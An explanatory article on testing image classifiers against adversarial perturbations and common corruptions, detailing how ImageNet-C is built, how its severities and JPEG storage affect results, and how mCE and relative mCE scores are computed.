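# Testing image classifiers with adversarial perturbations and common corruptions

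## What does a distribution-shift test set measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "teapot". Since the early 2010s, most have been deep neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations with millions of adjustable weights. During training, the network computes its outputs for a set of labelled images, a loss function measures how far those outputs are from the correct labels, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust each weight (Dodge and Karam, 2016, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*). The network outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

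Researchers evaluate a trained classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. Robustness research often uses ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet, the basis of the yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images that most papers use as the test set. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

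*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) spells out the usual reasoning behind test scores. Researchers assume that labelled images come from some distribution D and want to know the classifier's error rate over all of D. Nobody can compute that, so they estimate it from a finite sample. With 10,000 test images, the estimate differs from the true error rate by at most about one percentage point, at 95% confidence. But the estimate applies only to D. It doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on pictures from a cheaper camera, or from the same camera on a foggy morning.

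A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives in testing or use, and a distribution-shift test set deliberately includes such a difference. Most of these sets test covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. For example, the correct label for a school bus is still "school bus" when the bus is in fog. If the joint distribution of images x and labels y is written as p(x)p(y|x), covariate shift replaces p(x) with a different distribution q(x) and leaves p(y|x) unchanged. If the people labelling a new test set applied the word "mug" more loosely than earlier labellers did, p(y|x) would change, and the resulting errors would provide little information about the classifier.

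An altered image is assumed to have the same correct label as the clean original, and normally no human checks that the label still fits. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly for corrupted images.

### Clean, average and worst-case accuracy

Let f be the classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly:

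$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)=y]$$

A corruption is an alteration of an image, such as noise or blur, made without reference to any model. Given a set C of corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(c(x))=y]\right]$$

Testers apply one corruption, such as motion blur of a certain strength, to every test image and record the classifier's accuracy. They repeat this for the other corruptions in C and average the results. The definition gives each corruption a weight meant to approximate how often it occurs in the world. Every classifier is tested on the same corrupted images.

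The worst case works differently. Here an attacker may add a perturbation δ to each image, chosen for that image and that classifier, so long as its size stays within a perturbation budget ε. The image counts as a success only if the classifier is right for every permitted δ. Ford and colleagues put this in terms of the error set E, the set of all points in the space of possible images at which the classifier errs. Writing d(x, E) for the distance from an image x to the nearest such point, and p for the distribution of clean images, worst-case accuracy is

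$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\epsilon]$$

which is the probability that no error lies within ε of the image. An image that the classifier already gets wrong sits at distance zero and counts as a failure, so this figure can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute d(x, E) exactly for a large network. Ford and colleagues searched for nearby errors with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps guided by the model's gradients and, after each step, projects the result back into the allowed perturbation budget. This search can miss errors that exist. The robust accuracy that papers report is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried, so it is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Weak attacks miss more errors and make the reported accuracy too high.

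### Measuring the size of a change

The distance d needs a ruler. Most image files store each pixel as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, running from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest), as Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) explain in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. Robustness papers often rescale the range to 0–1. A CIFAR-10 image is then a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes to them. Two norms are in common use:

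$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The maximum norm, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single number in the image. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets every number change at once by up to eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the straight-line distance, which combines changes across the whole image.

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74, while changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. A budget of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted without the norm and the pixel scale. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used 0.5 as an L2 budget on ImageNet, where it is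 a small change. In L-infinity on the 0–1 scale, a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same grey rectangle.

### One perturbation per image, or one for all

The formula for adversarial robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich print differs from the one above in a way that is easy to miss. With b for the budget, it reads

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x+\delta)=y]$$

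The minimum is outside the probability, which literally means that the attacker picks a single δ and adds it to every image in the test set. Suppose the test set has two images, and one pattern makes the classifier mislabel only the first while another makes it mislabel only the second. The best single pattern leaves accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who can choose a pattern for each image reduces it to zero.

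Some attacks use one pattern for all images. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, call these universal adversarial perturbations and distinguish them from regular ones, which must be designed separately for each image. The printed formula is probably loose notation, since most papers that report robust accuracy mean the per-image version. Anyone who implements it as printed would measure universal robust accuracy, which is always at least as high as the per-image figure and usually overstates the model's robustness.

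### Why the average and the worst case come apart

A classifier can do very well on random noise and still make an error very close to the clean image. Ford and colleagues show this with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. Suppose it errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image, where the noise on each input value has standard deviation σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.23 from the clean image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical noisy copy in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions is much farther away, at 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54.

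So for this one image the average-case score is 99%, but the worst-case score is zero for any L2 budget above 0.23, which is less than a twentieth of the length of the noise. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, so hardly any of it points towards the boundary, while an attack puts its whole length in that direction.

Rusak and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard architecture at the time, classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy averaged 39.2% on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths to the ImageNet validation images. Accuracy by corruption type ranged from 68.0% for brightness changes to 23.8% for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixel values fully dark or fully bright.

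The same paper also reports attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, in a separate run where clean accuracy was 75.2%. An L2 budget of 0.12 cut accuracy to 41.1%, and an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut it to 18.1%. The L-infinity budget is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, finer than an ordinary image file can record. These results are historical and should not be taken to describe current models. Even in 2020, Rusak and colleagues got the same architecture to 52.6% on ImageNet-C by changing how they trained it.

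### Where the two kinds of test came from

Research on adversarial perturbations starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label while keeping pixel values within their legal range. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser, which succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although the photographs look unchanged to a person.

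Their paper already contrasts the average case with the worst case. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes such images with much less computation because it needs only one gradient step.

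Dodge and Karam argued that a deployed network will seldom encounter noise tailored to it, but will often encounter images that are out of focus or come from cheap sensors. They tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten per class, under blur, noise, reduced contrast and two forms of compression. Compression did little harm until quality was very low, but blur and noise did much more. At a noise standard deviation of 90 (presumably on the 0-to-255 scale), average accuracy fell below 20%. They remark that people still recognise these images easily, but they don't report measuring this.

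Hosseini and colleagues tried the same thing on a commercial product, Google's Cloud Vision service. They added impulse noise to 100 ImageNet images, starting at 5% of pixel values and adding 5% at a time until the service returned entirely different labels. This took 14.25% noise on average and never more than 35%. The service labeled a teapot with 10% noise "Biology". This procedure falls somewhere between the two definitions, since the noise is random but its amount depends on when the particular system fails. The result is closer to a measure of noise tolerance than to an average accuracy.

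*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, 2017) measured how networks compare with people, and *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) did so on a larger scale, with 82,880 laboratory trials. In the later study, observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose among 16 everyday categories. Three networks did the same task on twelve kinds of degraded image. People and networks were about level on greyscale and colour-swapped images. People did better on everything else, by a little for low contrast and by a lot for blur and uniform noise. The networks' errors were also skewed towards particular categories. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle.

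If people had failed on the same images, low accuracy on these test sets might only have meant that the images no longer contained enough information. The human scores show that much of that information remained, at least for these distortions.

### Edited images and new photographs

All the tests described so far use edited versions of existing pictures. Taori and colleagues call the resulting shifts synthetic and contrast them with natural shifts, which come from newly collected, unmodified images. Editing lets the tester control exactly what changes and by how much. Every edited picture also has an original to compare it with, so if accuracy falls on the same images, the edit is the only candidate cause.

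Researchers can't control what changes in new photographs as precisely as they can with programmed corruptions. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. Such a drop can come from chance in the sampling, from years of tuning models on the old test images, or from a real difference between the two collections. Recht and colleagues needed results from many models to argue that the collections differed. But new photographs also include variation that nobody thought to program, such as unusual viewpoints or cluttered scenes.

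A test can measure either an average or a worst case, whether or not it edits its images. Taori and colleagues also score classifiers on the worst frame in a short stretch of ordinary video, which is a worst-case test without any editing. Their tests include ImageNet-A, whose makers collected unmodified photographs from Flickr and other sites and kept only those that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

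## How is a corruption test set such as ImageNet-C built?

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C with one short program for each type of corruption. Each program takes a clean image and a severity from 1 to 5 and returns a corrupted image of the same size. They ran the programs on the ImageNet validation images and put the corrupted images online. They wanted every researcher to use the same images, because people who choose their own distortions can report only the ones their model handles well.

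### From one photograph to 75 test images

The corruption program works on images that have already been resized and cropped. For example, a validation photograph of a school bus might be 500 pixels wide and 375 high. The usual preparation for an ImageNet classifier shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels, which makes it 341 by 256, and then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224. This discards about 43% of the shrunken picture, in clean and corrupted tests alike. The program corrupts the remaining square and saves the result as a new file with the same label, "school bus".

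The order of these steps matters. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so shrinking the full photograph after adding random noise would remove roughly a third of the noise, enough to turn Gaussian noise of severity 5 into severity 4. Swapping the crop and the resize also changes the test, because the bus then fills a different share of the square.

TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, includes its own rebuild of ImageNet-C, with 50,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels for each setting. The notes to a later release list fixes to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding, so the two releases contain different test images under the same name.

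Applying 15 corruption types at five severities produces 75 versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million images, so a full test takes 75 times as long as a test on the clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made smaller test sets for faster experiments, including CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

### The fifteen types and the four extra ones

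Hendrycks and Dietterich group the corruptions into four families and provide one extra type per family for researchers to use while adjusting a model.

| Family | Types in the test | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) | Speckle noise, which is stronger where the image is brighter |
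| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur, a weighted average of neighbouring pixels |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter, like rain or mud on the lens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation (stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker |

The extra types bring the total to 19 types and 95 versions of each image. The imagenet-c package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, numbers all 19 functions in one list so that users can loop over them, with the last four reserved for validation. Averaging results over all 19 gives a score that isn't comparable with published ImageNet-C scores.

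Some of the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich call common are surely rarer than others. Few cameras, for example, stretch small patches of a picture. But including varied corruptions is useful because a fix for one kind of damage can make another kind worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned images with a standard noise-removal method before passing them to a ResNet-50, the benchmark's summary score, mean corruption error (mCE), rose from 76.7% to 82.1% (lower is better). They attribute this to the method also smoothing away fine detail in images that had no noise. A test set with only noise might have shown an improvement.

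### How four of the functions work

The settings below come from YAMLE, a Python machine-learning library whose code adapts the original ImageNet-C programs to other image sizes. Comments at the top of the code list the main changes: variable image size, a rewritten motion blur and the removal of the fast gradient sign method. They omit at least one other change, to the frosted-glass function, which now swaps all its pixels at once instead of one after another, so a pixel can no longer move several steps.

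YAMLE's fog function also stops with an error on a 224-pixel image, because it builds a fog pattern the same size as the image and the pattern's side must be a power of two. Its frost function rejects images larger than 64 pixels. YAMLE helps show how the corruptions work, but it can't replace the original repository for results that others are meant to reproduce.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
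|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation (ImageNet size) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation (CIFAR size) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Defocus, disc radius in pixels (ImageNet size) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Fog, density (ImageNet size) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog, density (CIFAR size) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| JPEG quality (ImageNet size) | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
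| JPEG quality (CIFAR size) | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

Gaussian noise is the simplest. The function rescales the pixel values to the range 0–1, adds an independent random number to each of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and cuts off anything that falls outside the range:

$$x'_i=\mathrm{clip}(x_i+n_i,\,0,\,1),\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

On the 0-to-255 scale, the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 20 at severity 1 and 97 at severity 5. Cutting values off at 0 and 255 has more effect as the noise grows. At severity 5, nearly a fifth of mid-grey values end up at 0 or 255, and a black value stays black half the time because negative noise can't make it any darker.

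Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, which spreads each point of light into a small disc. The function replaces every pixel with the average of the pixels inside a disc around it. The disc's radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1, where it covers 29 pixels, to 10 at severity 5, where it covers 317. The function also softens the disc's edge slightly. It uses no randomness, so the same image at the same severity always gives the same result.

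The fog function creates a pattern of uneven patches with the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm starts from the corners of a large square. It sets the centre to the average of the four corners plus a random amount, then sets the midpoint of each side to the average of its nearest neighbours plus another random amount. It repeats both steps in each of the four smaller squares this creates, with smaller random amounts each round, until every pixel has a value. A 256 × 256 pixel square takes eight rounds.

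The function rescales the finished pattern F to the range 0–1 and mixes it with the image. With c for the density and m for the brightest value in the image, the result is

$$x'=(x+cF)\,\frac{m}{m+c}$$

The fraction scales the sum back down so that no value exceeds the original's maximum. If m is 1, the fraction also equals the share of the original contrast that remains, which is 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. A second setting controls how fast the random amounts shrink from round to round. They shrink fourfold at severity 1 but only about twofold at severity 5, which makes severe fog more ragged as well as denser.

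The JPEG function saves the image at low quality and reopens it. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At low quality, this rounding removes most of the fine patterns and makes the edges of the blocks visible. The mildest ImageNet setting is quality 25, which is much lower than the quality usually used for pictures on the web.

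### What the severity numbers mean

Hendrycks and Dietterich evidently set the severities by hand. Each corruption function contains a list of five constants, and their paper gives no camera or weather measurements from which the constants could have come. They describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing". A severity is a position in the list and has no unit, so nobody can convert fog of severity 3 into metres of visibility.

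The same severity level can also be much harder for one type of corruption than for another. AlexNet makes errors on 43.5% of clean images. Averaged over the five severities, its error rate is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. The steps between levels are also uneven within a type. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on fog and contrast at each level. From severity 1 to 5, its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 51.0% in fog and from 68.2% to 9.7% on low contrast. Between severities 3 and 4, accuracy on low contrast dropped by 23 points, while accuracy in fog only fell from 59.5% to 58.1%. The small change in fog is unsurprising, since the fog density is 2.5 at both levels and only the raggedness changes.

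Sometimes a higher severity level applies a different kind of distortion. In YAMLE's version of the elastic transformation, the first two levels mostly skew the whole picture, moving its reference points by up to 22 and 45 pixels respectively on a 224-pixel image. The last three levels move those points by less than 5 pixels and mostly ripple the picture locally. A model that handles ripples well but skewing badly could therefore score higher at severity 5 than at severity 2.

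An average over ImageNet-C depends on all these choices. Severe fog counts as much as a slight change in brightness, regardless of how often each occurs in the world. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption type by AlexNet's to make the types more comparable, but this doesn't weight them by how common they are. If they had made the noise milder, every model's average accuracy would be higher, and models that handle noise well would have less of an advantage.

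Test sets that share corruption names can use widely different constants, as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C do. Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C reaches the mildest ImageNet-C level only at severity 3, and its highest level, 0.10, falls between the first two ImageNet-C levels. The severest CIFAR-10-C fog is as dense as the mildest ImageNet-C fog, and the harshest CIFAR-10-C JPEG compression preserves more quality than the mildest in ImageNet-C.

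The difference is sensible because a blur disc with a radius of 10 pixels would cover almost a third of a 32×32 image but much less of a 224×224 one. For the first three levels of CIFAR defocus, the radius is half a pixel or less, so the disc is a single pixel and only the edge smoothing blurs the image. Still, a result such as "accurate up to severity 4" on CIFAR-10-C doesn't carry over to ImageNet-C.

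### The problem with saving the images as JPEGs

The 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C would take up about 564 gigabytes without compression, which may be why Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEGs. They note that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has a little JPEG damage. Images in the JPEG category are compressed twice.

Ford and colleagues found that JPEG compression of the corrupted images had a very large effect on accuracy. They trained an Inception v3 on images with added Gaussian noise, choosing a new standard deviation between 0 and 0.4 each time, a range that includes all five ImageNet-C settings. They then tested it on the released JPEG files and on images they made by running the corruption code on the clean validation images, which they passed straight to the model without saving. On Gaussian noise of severity 5, the model scored 57% on the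 images made in memory and 10% on the JPEGs. In their example, the model classified a picture of a space shuttle as a "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and as a "submarine" afterward, although people have trouble seeing any difference between the two pictures.

The ordinary Inception v3 lost much less, so the choice of files changes the comparison between the two models as well as their scores. The table gives accuracies in per cent from Ford and colleagues, with the Gaussian noise figures averaged over the five severities.

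| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG | Noise-trained, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Fog, severity 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |

Training on noise improves accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the corrupted images are tested in memory, but by less than 4 points when they are tested as saved JPEGs. For fog and contrast, the ranking of the models also changes. The ordinary model is more accurate at every severity level in memory, but the noise-trained model is more accurate on the JPEGs at the three mildest levels of each corruption. If one paper's results were measured in memory and another's on the JPEGs, the difference between them may come entirely from the JPEGs.

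A plausible explanation is that the noise-trained model had learned to ignore noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. JPEG's rounding makes the noise correlated within each block, and the model's training data had no noise of that kind. An ordinary model never learned to ignore independent noise, so it would not lose that advantage when the images are compressed.

Ford and colleagues attribute the whole drop to compression artefacts. That may not be the full explanation.

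The ordinary model also lost six points in the mildest fog, where there is little fine noise for JPEG compression to disturb. A difference in cropping or resizing between the two versions could have contributed. Compressing the in-memory images and retesting the model on them would show whether compression alone explains the drop.

Contrary to what this finding suggests, the benchmark's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommends using the released JPEGs rather than computing corruptions in memory, so that everyone gets the same images. This is reasonable because noise, fog, snow and several other functions draw random numbers, so two people who run the code without a shared seed will test on different images. However, the fixed files could be stored in a format other than JPEG.

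CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its images are small enough to store exactly. According to the download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption type is stored as one array. The first 10,000 images in the array have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5, and all types share one label file. An array of 50,000 such images takes up about 154 megabytes. Ford and colleagues confirm that storing the images in this format does not degrade them further.

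### Sequences of small changes

ImageNet-C tests a model on individual corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion set, ImageNet-P, to test whether a model's prediction stays the same while an image changes slightly. For each validation image, they made ten sequences of more than 30 frames, one for each perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. The full set has over 15 million frames.

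In eight of the ten sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the frame before. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. The two noise sequences start with the clean image, and each later frame is that image with new, very faint noise added. Because these later frames have no order, the tester compares each one with the clean image.

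The score depends on how often the predicted class changes, not on whether it is correct, so a model that gives the school bus the same wrong label in every frame is perfectly stable. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-18 changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture gradually changed size. ImageNet-P comes as MP4 video, which normally uses lossy compression too, so the frames probably contain some small unintended changes.

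### Corruptions that take account of depth

The fog function in ImageNet-C ignores distance, so a bus 10 metres away gets as much fog, on average, as the hill behind it. In real fog, the share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. If the bus keeps 80% of its contrast at 10 metres, a hill at 100 metres keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real defocus also depends on distance, since a lens focused on the bus blurs the hill.

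*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) describes corruptions that use each pixel's distance from the camera. Fog thickens with distance, focus blur can fall on the foreground or the background, and camera motion smears near objects more than far ones. Using distance makes the images more realistic, but ImageNet photographs come without distance measurements, so a separate neural network has to estimate them. This adds a source of error, because a wrong estimate puts the fog in the wrong place.

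### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Hendrycks and Dietterich intend ImageNet-C to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen in training. They therefore ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise.

The rule distinguishes corruptions by name, but corruptions with different names can be very similar. The noise-trained Inception v3 was trained on Gaussian noise but not on shot noise or impulse noise. When the corruptions were applied in memory, its accuracy was 67.5% on shot noise and 66.4% on impulse noise, practically the same as on Gaussian noise, while the ordinary model scored below 39% on both. Ford and colleagues excluded Gaussian noise from their overall average for fairness but kept the other two noise types. *On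 Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports that recent training methods did markedly worse on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

### A recipe for a new test set

Someone who needs a corruption test for, say, roadside cameras could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the types from what actually damages images at the site, such as rain on the lens, headlight glare and the camera's own compression. Include types that call for opposite remedies, like noise and blur, so that a fix for one can't hide the harm it does to the other.

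2. Settle the image preparation before writing any corruption code, and publish the image size, the order of the steps and the software versions. Make a "severity 0" as well, in which clean images go through every step except the corruption. If accuracy falls on those, the preparation or the storage is at fault.

3. Tie the severities to something measurable where possible, such as exposure time or metres of visibility. Where that isn't possible, run a few models and some human observers on a pilot set, and adjust the settings until the levels are reasonably spaced. Report results for each level, since users may disagree about the weights.

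4. Compute the random seed for each image from its file name, the corruption type and the severity. Anyone can then regenerate a single image without running the whole set, and every photograph still gets its own fog.

5. Save the results in a lossless format such as PNG, with checksums so that users can verify their copies. If the set becomes too large, use fewer photographs. With 5,000 of them, 75 versions need about 56 gigabytes before compression, and the sampling error on each accuracy is still at most about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

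6. Hold back whole families of corruption for the final test. If developers may train on Gaussian noise, shot noise tells them little about new kinds of damage.

7. Forbid training on the test corruptions and on close relatives of them, and list the permitted alterations by name and strength. Developers should also tune their models on separate validation types, because choosing the best of fifty models by its test score fits the model to the test even if no test image ever enters the training data.

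## How is a corruption score calculated, and what does it leave out?

A full run of ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates for a model, one for each of the 15 corruption types at each of the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich condense them into a single number. For each corruption type c, they add up the model's five error rates and divide the sum by AlexNet's total for the same type. The result is the corruption error:

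$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here E is the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

### How ResNet-50 gets 76.7

AlexNet misclassifies 60.7% of JPEG-compressed images, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 47%, so its corruption error for JPEG is 77%. ResNet-50's other corruption errors, rounded to whole percentages, are as follows:

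| Family | Corruption errors of ResNet-50 (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | 245 |
| Blur | Defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | 322 |
| Weather | Snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | 276 |
| Digital | Contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 | 310 |

The total is 1,153, and dividing by 15 gives 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, a difference small enough to come from the rounding.

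ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but it gets about 61% of the corrupted images wrong. The 61% comes from multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error rate for that type and averaging the results, and it is in line with the 39.2% accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured. A classifier that got every image wrong would have an mCE of about 129%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are much harder than others. After the division, halving AlexNet's errors on brightness improves the score as much as halving them on impulse noise, although the first removes 28 percentage points of error and the second removes 46. One percentage point of error therefore counts 1.6 times as much on brightness as on impulse noise. They note that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, which would make mCE an ordinary average error. But each baseline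 weights the corruption types differently, so changing it could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

### Two summaries that disagree

A low mCE can come from tolerating corruption well or simply from being accurate to begin with. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate how much the error rises above its level on clean images:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

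The average over the 15 corruption types is the relative mCE. The formula in their paper lacks the inner brackets, but their published values can be reproduced only by subtracting the clean error at every severity.

JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7%, an increase of about 17 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 47%, an increase of about 23 points. ResNet-50's relative corruption error on JPEG is therefore 132%, even though it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on those images. The table shows both summaries as percentages for seven networks from the paper.

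| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 scores better than AlexNet on mCE but worse on relative mCE. Of the two, ResNet-50 is the better choice for classifying damaged photographs, because it makes fewer errors on all 15 corruption types. Relative mCE is for researchers who want to know whether newer designs lose less accuracy when images get worse. There was no such improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had "barely changed" and that the better mCE scores mostly reflected better accuracy on clean images.

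That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it can't lose more than 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. Under corruption, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%, which looks like real progress. A program that guesses at random would also get an ideal relative mCE of about zero, because corruption barely changes its accuracy, so the score is meaningful only alongside the clean error.

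The conclusion also applies only to the models from AlexNet to ResNet. DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-101, which combine features from more parts of the network, beat AlexNet on both summary scores. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage.

### What recent papers report

Researchers do not all use the same metric today. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still uses mCE and lists ResNet-50 at 76.7. Its training method favours the parts of a network that corruption disturbs least. The method lowers the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a 2022 network, from 53.6 to 50.7, but also lowers its clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%.

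*DINOv3* (August 2025) reports a far lower score on ImageNet-C, 19.6, for its 7-billion-parameter network. That was the best result among several large pretrained image networks, ahead of PEcore at 22.7 and DINOv2 at 24.1. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet. The results table marks the column "lower is better" but doesn't define the score. If it is an mCE, the DINOv3 network misclassifies roughly 15% of the corrupted images, and if it is a plain error rate, nearly 20%. Either would be far below ResNet-50's 61%.

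These networks took in images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, while the released ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide. The researchers must have enlarged the files or generated the corruptions again, and these two methods may give different scores. Comparing networks within the table is more informative. PEcore and SigLIP 2 score almost the same on clean images, at 89.3% and 89.1%, but their ImageNet-C scores are 22.7 and 30.0.

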